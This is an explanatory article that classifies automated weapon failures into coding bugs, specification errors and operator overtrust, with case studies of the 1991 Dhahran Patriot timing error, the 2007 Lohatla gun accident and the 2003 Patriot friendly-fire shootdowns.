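# Coding bugs, specification errors and operator overtrust in automated weapon failures

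## Three kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

An automated weapon uses software to detect, classify or engage targets, with or without human approval of each shot. Many defend ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles, which can leave a crew only seconds to respond. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has been in service since the early 1980s. Its radar and computer track objects in the sky, and a small crew in a control station either approves each shot or supervises while the computer fires.

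Automated weapons have missed missiles they should have stopped and destroyed friendly and civilian aircraft. The causes fall into three main kinds. An *implementation defect*, or coding bug, means that the software departs from its requirements or design. A *specification error* means that the system does what the requirement called for, but the requirement was wrong or incomplete for the conditions of use. *Operator overtrust* means that a person accepts a wrong machine output despite having the time, information and authority to reject it. Each kind needs a different repair. A programmer can fix a bug by correcting the code, but a specification error requires correcting the requirement, because checking the code against a bad requirement will only confirm that the two match. Neither repair helps much if crews approve every recommendation on the screen.

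### From radar echo to launch

The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual of December 2020 divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. A radar first sweeps the sky and picks up an echo. Software joins successive echoes into a track, a record of one object's positions over time and therefore its speed, height and heading. The system then classifies the track, for example as a cruise missile, and tries to separate real targets from decoys. Identification is the wider question of whether the object is friendly or hostile. The next step is to estimate where and when the object will arrive and to choose a launcher. The system then recommends a shot or fires one. Afterwards the crew or the software assesses the result and may shoot again.

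A mistake early in this sequence spreads to the later steps. If the software classifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, it will then calculate an impact point for a missile that does not exist, and the crew will see a coherent but wrong picture.

One check on the radar picture is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply with a code. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes IFF as a cooperative system, meaning that it works only if the aircraft has a functioning transponder and answers. The Army's field manual *FM 44-46* lists the tones that a gunner hears after a query. A correct reply in Mode 4, a coded military mode, produces the tone for "positive friend". Without one, the equipment tries Mode 3, where a reply produces only "possible friend". A wrong reply or no reply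 means "unknown". A correct code is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A crew or program that treats "unknown" as "hostile" is making an assumption, because the lack of a reply is poor evidence that an aircraft is an enemy.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

In semi-automatic mode the system fires only when a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Patriot has both modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its operators can also abort a missile in flight. A person who makes all or most of the decisions is usually described as "in the loop", and one who monitors and intervenes as "on the loop".

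*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation adapted from Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Its automatic mode corresponds to level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto. Although the two levels are adjacent, the operator's job changes a great deal between them. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches to automatic as trading control to the computer rather than sharing it. Hawley later complained that Patriot's automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can steer an engagement once it has begun.

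Current Army doctrine ties the mode to the type of target. Crews may engage aircraft, drones and cruise missiles only in what the Army calls manual mode, where the operator confirms the computer's recommendation or selects the target personally. The Army says this reduces the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. Against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal, crews may choose either mode and typically use automatic because there is so little time. This arrangement depends on the software classifying targets correctly. If it labels a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile, as Patriot's did with a British Tornado in 2003, doctrine allows crews to engage the jet in automatic mode.

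### The classification test

Official labels seldom help to sort failures by cause. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that on 6 December 2026 the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". On the same day, the US military attributed the loss of an F-16 two days earlier to incorrect targeting by another American aircraft. Both terms name an outcome that bad code, a bad requirement or a careless approval could each produce. The investigation is still open, so nobody outside it can attribute the F-16's loss to any of these causes.

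Three questions do the sorting:

1. Did the code depart from its requirement? If so, there is an implementation defect.
2. If it did not, was the requirement wrong for the conditions? If so, there is a specification error.
3. Did a person with time, information and authority accept the wrong output? If so, there is operator overtrust, whatever the answers about the code and the requirement.

A hypothetical gun guards an airbase against rockets. It resembles the Army's Land-Based Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun that has its own radar and automatically searches for, tracks, evaluates and engages threats. The hypothetical gun has one requirement, which is to fire at anything that approaches faster than 200 metres per second.

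Suppose the gun, in automatic mode, shoots at a friendly helicopter flying at 75 metres per second. Investigators find that the radar reports speed in feet per second and that the programmer forgot to convert it to metres per second, so the software compared 246 with 200 and fired. Software that followed the requirement, crude as it is, would not have fired, so this is an implementation defect.

The programmer fixes the conversion, and a week later the gun shoots at a friendly jet coming home at 240 metres per second. This time the failure is a specification error, because the code met the requirement, but whoever wrote the requirement was thinking about rockets and forgot about fast jets.

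Suppose the same jet approaches while the gun is in semi-automatic mode. The speed rule produces a recommendation to fire. The screen shows a correct IFF reply, and the operator has twenty seconds and full authority to refuse, but approves the shot. The event gets two codes, specification error for the speed rule and operator overtrust for the approval. The overtrust code would not apply if the operator had only two seconds, or if the IFF reply were hidden three menus down.

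A person at the console therefore does not necessarily have the required "time, information and authority." Hawley even argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, a fully automated system.

Telling a bug from a bad requirement also takes access to the requirements document, which is often secret for weapons. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published only a short summary of its review of Patriot's performance in Iraq; the full report is classified. When outsiders know what the software did but can't find out what its designers required it to do, they have to classify the failure as undecided between implementation defect and specification error.

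Two engineering checks, verification and validation, correspond to this distinction. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. For the gun, a tester could simulate radar returns from objects at 199 and 201 metres per second and confirm that the gun fires only at the faster one. This test would immediately expose the missing unit conversion, but the corrected gun would pass it and still shoot at the jet. Validation checks that the specification suits the real use. Testers would need to identify what else flies faster than 200 metres per second near an airbase and, preferably, fly it past the unloaded gun.

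### Confusing displays and "human error"

A badly designed display counts as a specification error, even where investigators call the result human error. Somebody chose what the screen shows, in what order and how prominently. If the screen matches that design and a trained crew still misreads it under the pressure of a real engagement, the design was wrong for the conditions. If the screen does not match the design, the fault is an ordinary bug. An operator who cannot find or understand information in the time available effectively does not have it, which also points to a specification error rather than overtrust.

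The Defense Science Board similarly listed Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software together in its summary as a poor match for the conditions of the 2003 war. But after one of Patriot's losses that year, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

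This convention could excuse plain carelessness. A reasonable check is to ask whether another trained crew, with the same screen and the same amount of time, would probably have made the same mistake. If most crews would have read the display correctly, the failure is still coded as overtrust.

### Immediate and contributory causes

Since one event may have several codes, it helps to record the role each failure played. The immediate cause is the failure that led directly to the weapon firing wrongly or not firing when it should have. A contributory cause made that failure more likely or removed a chance to catch it. In the semi-automatic version of the gun, the operator's approval is the immediate cause and the speed rule is a contributory cause.

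Real failures can be hard to sort into these three kinds. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot incidents generally involved complex chains of events, often with too little data to determine the exact causes. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users), Hawley (2007) found automation bias among Patriot crews but warned against laying too much blame on them. He traced their shortcomings to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

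Distinguishing immediate from contributory causes guards against two distortions. Operators usually act last, so counting only immediate causes will make them look responsible for a large share of accidents. Counting every contributory cause will implicate the code, the requirements and the crew in almost any accident if investigators look back far enough.

### What the three kinds leave out

Some losses happen even when the code is correct, the requirement is sound and the operator is alert. A radar component can break. A battery can lose its link to headquarters and, with it, information about which aircraft are flying where. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a crew may fire, can permit a shot that should not be taken. An enemy can deceive the system with jamming, false signals or decoys. A person can also reject a correct machine output.

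Some failures are hard to classify, and those caused by enemy deception are the hardest. The Army's manual describes decoys, flares, chaff and electronic jamming as normal tactics for an attacker. A requirement that ignores them doesn't cover the conditions in which the weapon will be used, so if a decoy fools a system built to that requirement, the failure is partly a specification error. A failure caused by a trick that no designer could reasonably have foreseen belongs to none of the three kinds.

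### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Operator overtrust describes one act in one event, while *automation bias* is a measured tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin distinguish two forms of this bias in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026). In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect guidance, as the gun's operator did by approving a shot at the jet. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, the invented gun would ignore a drone flying at 40 metres per second. A guard who watches that drone approach on a camera but waits for the alarm makes an error of omission.

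A single bad approval does not show that an operator has automation bias. If a system has been right 999 times out of 1,000, relying on it may be reasonable in general, even if the operator was wrong to approve the one recommendation that a visible IFF reply contradicted. Measuring bias requires repeated decisions with known right answers, which accident reports rarely contain.

*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues argue that it is distinct from automation bias rather than the other end of the same scale. Strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but the absence of bias does not produce aversion, because a well-calibrated person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice and so shows neither. Telling crews to trust the machine less could therefore lead them to miss incoming missiles instead of firing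 at the wrong targets. Hawley notes that operators who restrict the automation too tightly may be unable to cope with a mass attack.

### Learned systems

In the examples so far, somebody wrote the rule down. In a *learned system*, behaviour comes largely from a model trained on data. Instead of setting a limit of 200 metres per second, engineers would collect thousands of recorded tracks, label each one "rocket", "jet" or "bird", and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. No line of code contains the rule for telling a rocket from a jet, so it is harder to check whether the code departed from its requirement. The model also depends heavily on which tracks were recorded. If they include no jets flying low and fast, the model may handle such a jet badly even though it scored well on every track in the collection. This kind of gap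 between training data and conditions of use is called *distribution shift*, and war makes it especially likely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and verify a system.

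## Investigations of faulty code and machinery: Dhahran 1991 and Lohatla 2007

Outside investigators rarely get to read the code of a weapon that failed, but they did after the Scud attack on Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base did not fire at the missile. A congressional subcommittee asked the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, whether a software problem had played a part. For GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the auditors interviewed the Army staff who maintained Patriot's software, read the programs for surveillance, tracking and engagement, and redid the key calculations behind the Army's correction. They confirmed the Army's finding that a timekeeping error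 had made the radar search the wrong place.

### The clock arithmetic

When Patriot's radar first detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks. The radar then ignores everything outside the range gate, a region around that predicted point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system finds nothing there and does not engage.

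The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the computer started, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100…, continue forever, but Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits.

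The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out from the published figures where the digits must have stopped. As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explained in July 1992, the figures fit a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary digits, which is too small by about 0.000000095. (The remaining bit presumably held the sign. Keeping 24 digits after the point would have lost only about 0.000000036.)

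Alpha Battery, the unit at the air base, had been running for over 100 hours without a restart. In 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and losing 0.000000095 seconds on each tick adds up to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Gate shift according to GAO (metres) | Gate shift at 3,750 mph (metres, to the nearest 5) | Shift as a share of the gate |
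|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 45 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 275 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 | 250% |

The two columns of distances differ because GAO was inconsistent about the missile's speed. Its shift of 687 metres implies a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second, and so do its other distances, allowing for rounding. But its text gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would produce a shift of about 575 metres. GAO does not explain the difference, but whoever calculated the distances may have assumed a faster missile. Saǧlam (2016) notes in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper that draws on accounts from the early 1990s, that Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range. A longer range generally requires a higher speed.

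The mismatch doesn't affect the diagnosis. Data from Israeli Patriot units had shown a shift of 20 percent of the gate after eight hours, and Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, whatever its size in metres, and Alpha Battery had run for five times as long.

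### Why the errors did not cancel

Skeel pointed out that rounding alone does not explain the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, so how long the system has been running should not matter. If the software converts both clock readings with the same slightly low value of 0.1, both are about 0.34 seconds too low after 100 hours, but subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves roughly two millimetres.

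According to Skeel, the errors survived because programmers had improved only part of the code. The software was about 20 years old and written in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. When the Army took Patriot to the Gulf, programmers modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one change added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The subroutine was needed in about half a dozen places in the program, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them.

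Suppose the radar sends one pulse at exactly 100 hours and another a second later. The old conversion gives the first time as 359,999.66 seconds, and the new one gives the second time as 360,001.00. The software calculates an interval of 1.34 seconds instead of 1, so it places the gate more than half a kilometre too far along the missile's path. The rounding error would have done almost no harm if programmers had left the old conversion everywhere.

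Skeel's account is the best evidence that a coding bug caused the Dhahran failure, but it credits "further inquiries" without naming who answered them, and GAO does not mention the subroutine. The Israeli data support the account indirectly. A rounding error that the software applied consistently could not have moved the range gate by 20 percent in eight hours, so something must have stopped the errors from cancelling.

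### Testing the label "coding bug"

If Skeel is right, somebody had decided that certain calculations needed a more accurate time, but the finished program did not provide it in all of them. This would be an implementation defect, because the code departed from its design, and code reviews and engineering standards are meant to catch such defects.

The argument that the failure was a specification error rests on the Army's original requirements. Designers built Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. If the requirement was to work for a few hours, the code arguably met it, since even after eight hours the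 gate had shifted by less than the 50 percent at which tracking fails. Testers who checked Patriot against that requirement would have had no reason to run it for 100 hours.

Nobody outside the programme can settle this from the published record. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that the auditors never say whether the written requirements limited running time. They report only that the Army did not expect long continuous operation, which is weaker than a requirement.

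Ladkin also identifies two faults in the design. The software represented time too imprecisely for the calculation, and it used time since start-up where it needed only the time between two events. Avoiding either fault would have prevented the error, so causal logic alone cannot rank one above the other. Ladkin assumes that the battery fired and missed, whereas GAO found that it never engaged the Scud, but this does not affect his argument. He does not consider the half-installed subroutine. If that story is true, the software did subtract one time from another, but the mixture of conversions made the result inaccurate.

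Others think the important failure was in the organisation. The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They nevertheless corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. According to GAO, they did not use the Israeli data to work out when Patriot would stop tracking Scuds. The calculation is simple, since a 20 percent shift after eight hours implies a 50 percent shift, enough to lose the target, after 20 hours.

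On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to matter. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero and taken 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every few hours would probably have been enough. Saǧlam reports that the tapes with the corrected software left the United States on 23 February, a week after its release, and reached Riyadh the next day without the highest delivery priority. They got to Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the Scud hit.

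Hefley (1992), in *Re*, a post to an online discussion of the auditors' report, argued that the programme office had caused these problems by failing to understand how crews were using the system and failing to tell them clearly what to do, and that programming language and hardware had nothing to do with them. Ding (2024) likewise stresses that specialists knew the cause and had a patch, but gave the upgrade too little priority because they discounted the possibility of long runs without a restart.

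The reply is that the vague warning and the slow delivery of the corrected software explain why a known fault stayed in service, but not why the range gate moved. Both would have been harmless if the code had been correct. The Army's repair also supports this view, because it changed the software so that it could run for longer and left the crews' way of operating alone. However, a clear instruction to restart would also have prevented the failure, without any change to the code. The reply is therefore a good argument that the code was the immediate cause, but a much weaker one for ignoring everything else.

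The most defensible classification of the Dhahran failure is an implementation defect as the immediate cause, with the assumption of short running times as a contributing specification error. Classifying the immediate cause this way depends heavily on Skeel's account. If the designers knowingly accepted the drift because they expected batteries to run for only a few hours, the immediate cause would instead be a specification error. The problems with the warning and the delivery were management failures that contributed but fit none of the three categories.

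According to Saǧlam, a unit further forward had tracked the Scud and the crew at Dhahran were expecting it, but it did not appear on their screens. Operator overtrust does not apply, because the crew had no target to approve or reject. They had the authority to restart the computer, but nobody had told them how many hours it could run before it needed restarting.

Later writers have mostly kept the software label. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) traces the failure to a defect in timekeeping but also blames unchecked "software assumptions", which sounds more like a bad requirement. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) calls it an "aging-related bug", meaning one whose effects build up as a program runs. That term describes how the fault behaved and leaves open whether the code or the requirement was wrong.

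### The gun at Lohatla

At Lohatla, the dispute was over whether software had anything to do with the deaths. On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns were firing at ground targets during an exercise at the army's Combat Training Centre in Lohatla, Northern Cape. The guns, Swiss-designed Oerlikon GDF Mark Vs with two 35-millimetre barrels each, stood in a row 20 metres apart. The gun on the far right had a stoppage. Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told the National Assembly (2007) four days later that technicians repaired it while the others continued firing. It then swung completely to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

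Accounts of the burst differ widely. The minister spoke of 15 to 20 shots from one barrel in an eighth of a second, while his written statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), gives the same number in under a second. Neither is plausible, because each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so 15 to 20 shots would take roughly two seconds. The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The length of the burst matters for the cause, because a long one would suggest that the crew could not stop the gun, while a two-second burst would have given them almost no chance to try.

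Suspicion fell on the software within days. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, interviewed Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the army's air defence artillery in the mid-1990s. Young said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. Testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to keep it from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. He had also heard at the time that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of the Mark V. South Africa, then under an arms embargo, automated the guns without the manufacturer. Young's account is a reason to examine the control software, but it is one man's recollection of trials a decade earlier and is weak evidence of what happened to this gun.

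The official inquiry instead found a mechanical fault. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, the minister announced in January 2008 that the link between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox had broken on the gun, number 124. The traverse gearbox turns the gun from side to side, and the lever, judging by its full name, selects between hand and motor drive. A technical committee found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. The board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the military and the police had ruled out a software glitch and human negligence.

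Good evidence supports the mechanical explanation. A fifth of the guns had sheared pins, which is physical evidence of a widespread weakness, and the crews had set all eight guns to manual that morning. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel. The computer limits where the gun may point only in electric mode. On the official account, then, the automation was largely out of use during one of the best-known accidents with an automated weapon.

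### Why the published findings do not settle the category

A sheared pin would normally put the accident outside the three kinds, with other broken hardware. But the public summary identifies only what broke, not what then supplied the force to swing a heavy gun whose barrel should have been clamped. If a motor drove it, investigators would need to know what signal the motor was receiving and whether the control electronics had sent it. Semono's report mentions no accidents with the other guns that had sheared pins, so a broken pin may be dangerous only in combination with something else, such as a particular setting or the repair that technicians had just finished.

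Missing safeguards are another possibility. After the findings came out, Young told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which keep a gun within a set arc, seemed not to have been in place. He said they would also have cut the electrical and hydraulic systems, and he was sure there had been negligence. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, asked a similar question about the gun's static safety pins in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. Leaving out a stop that the procedure required would be a human failure, though not overtrust, because no machine output was involved. If the procedure did not require stops for live firing in manual mode, that would be a specification error. The board's call for a redesign also suggests the fault went beyond one worn part.

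The board's full report might answer these questions, but a week before the announcement, the ministry told the Mail & Guardian that it was unlikely to release the whole document (*Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008). Groenewald was still asking for it under a later minister. According to the abstract of Kirsten's conference poster, *Accident investigation* (2008), the technical committee's task was to investigate a failure that a separate review board had already identified. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but it may also mean that the committee examined the broken link more closely than the software.

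The early suspicion of a software error has persisted despite the finding. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (2025) still says people believed the accident was a software error, though it allows for a mechanical failure, and cites press coverage from 2007. On the public evidence, the cause was probably mechanical, but a question about the safeguards remains unresolved.

### What such investigations can prove about code

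Proving that a program contains a fault is easier than proving that it contains none. At Dhahran the auditors could point to specific instructions, calculate the size of the error and compare it with what the Israelis had seen. Clearing the software at Lohatla is harder because a momentary fault in a control program, unlike a sheared pin, may leave no trace. The defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman told a newspaper, in a remark that ITWeb repeated, that if a computer error was to blame, the reason might never be found. To rule out a software fault with any confidence, engineers would have to break the pin on a test gun and check whether the gun swings with the control electronics connected and with them disconnected.

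The proven fault at Dhahran explains why Patriot did not fire, but correct code might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

Because Alpha Battery recorded no data, the link between the fault and this particular Scud is also an inference, though a strong one. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and GAO found that US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army learned of the drift from their data two weeks before the attack.

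## Investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Twelve years after Patriot failed to fire at a real missile at Dhahran, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq. The software had classified both jets as missiles. The first was a British Tornado bomber and the second a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and three airmen died. American boards investigated both losses, and a British board also investigated the Tornado's. Most of their findings are secret. The British published a six-page summary, which is by far the most detailed official account available to the public. The best public account of the F/A-18 shootdown comes from Hawley, whom the Army asked in 2004 to explain how its crews had made such mistakes.

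### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the interceptor hit the jet at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

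Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by how they fly and by other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

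A reply in Mode 4 would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew thought theirs was working and so had no reason to use them.

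The battery could also have queried the jet in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis (McCarthy, 2013), points out that a battery normally gets such settings over a data link from headquarters. Without the link, the crew would have had to find the codes elsewhere and type them in. The link would also have brought identifications from other sensors, such as AWACS radar planes. McCarthy thinks the radio relay was too slow to replace the link during an apparent missile attack.

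If the power failure disabled every transponder mode, the missing codes made no difference, because the Tornado could not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The board concluded only that the lack of codes made the accident more likely. The missing data link probably mattered more, since it could have identified the Tornado without the transponder.

The investigators disagree about how long the crew had to act. The Ministry of Defence estimates about one minute, and says the system would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed if the crew had waited. Hawley estimates less than ten seconds. The British figure deserves more weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing how fast crews must react to ballistic missiles. The two estimates may also start from different moments.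 If the crew had a minute, they could have waited, though they believed a missile was about to hit them.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the transponder failure caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Others included the route, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The British account is more convincing, because a failed transponder explains only why the jet was not identified as friendly. It was classified as an incoming missile because the classification criteria were very broad.

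### The F-16 and the standby order

UPI (2003) reported that after the Tornado's loss, a British commander said he could "categorically assure" his crews that the danger was over, because the Americans had revised their rules of engagement. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy system and fired a missile that hit the battery, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, but nobody was hurt. UPI repeated a newspaper report that the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the console to accept or reject the computer's actions.

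Commanders also had batteries put their launchers on standby as a safeguard, according to Hawley. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and selecting targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system showed a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the battalion's command post, wanted to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or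 forgot it under pressure.

The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys a target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker during the final approach. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker detected White's jet instead.

Keeping the launchers on standby failed as a safeguard because it changed what an ordinary order did. A command that sounds like "get ready" became the last step between the computer's decision to fire and a launch, so anyone who forgot which mode the batteries were in could fire without meaning to.

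Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command post, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet, also took it for a missile, and thought it was being targeted. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command post ordered two missiles launched. Central Command did not explain why all three misidentified the jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the published findings did not specify which ones.

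The two versions differ on whether the track was false or a real jet with the wrong label, and on whether the command post ordered a launch or only readiness.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, has suggested a mechanism that could settle the first conflict. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If two Patriot radars illuminate the same aircraft, one may also pick up the other's pulse reflected off it. Suppose this pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond after the radar's own echo. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves the distance to allow for the return trip, so it places a second object 15 kilometres behind the aircraft. Because the beam slopes upwards, this false target also appears higher than the aircraft. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol argues that for certain altitudes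 and distances between radars, the false target's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

If Postol is right, the missile track was false but a real aircraft produced it, so Hawley and Central Command could each be partly right. His explanation would also account for why a friendly jet was near the false track, which Hawley attributes to bad luck. But Postol calls this a guess in his title, and he had to estimate where the batteries were.

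*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a Dallas television journalist who had travelled with the battalion, supports Hawley's account of the order. It cites sources who said that an officer told the battery to bring its launchers up to operate, and that this set off an automatic launch. They also said that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The operators could have opened a tab showing whether the object was flying as fast as a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

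About 100 miles to the south, another battery was tracking the F/A-18 that White had been following. The jet's symbol changed from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile, and the battery had orders to launch. According to Riggs, the officers examined the flight data first and did not fire. This is the best evidence that a Patriot crew could catch the error, but it comes from unnamed sources, and the second battery had more time because it was farther back. Riggs's sources were also not always right. They said the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, which contradicts the British board.

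### Rare errors in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, but no such attacks occurred.

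The third shortfall mostly concerns how heavily friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights), while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in the region, it estimated that the possible sightings of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If every battery had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings. An error rate of one fatal mistake per million sightings would then produce two or three shootdowns, which is consistent with the two that occurred.

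The same numbers determine how much a crew should trust a missile symbol. Suppose Patriot recognises all nine real missiles but also labels a small share of friendly flights as missiles.

| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of missile alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |

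Even if a system had labeled 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly, about four out of five of its missile alarms in this war would have been false. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles, only about 4 percent of the alarms from an equally accurate system would have been false, and crews would have been right to believe them.

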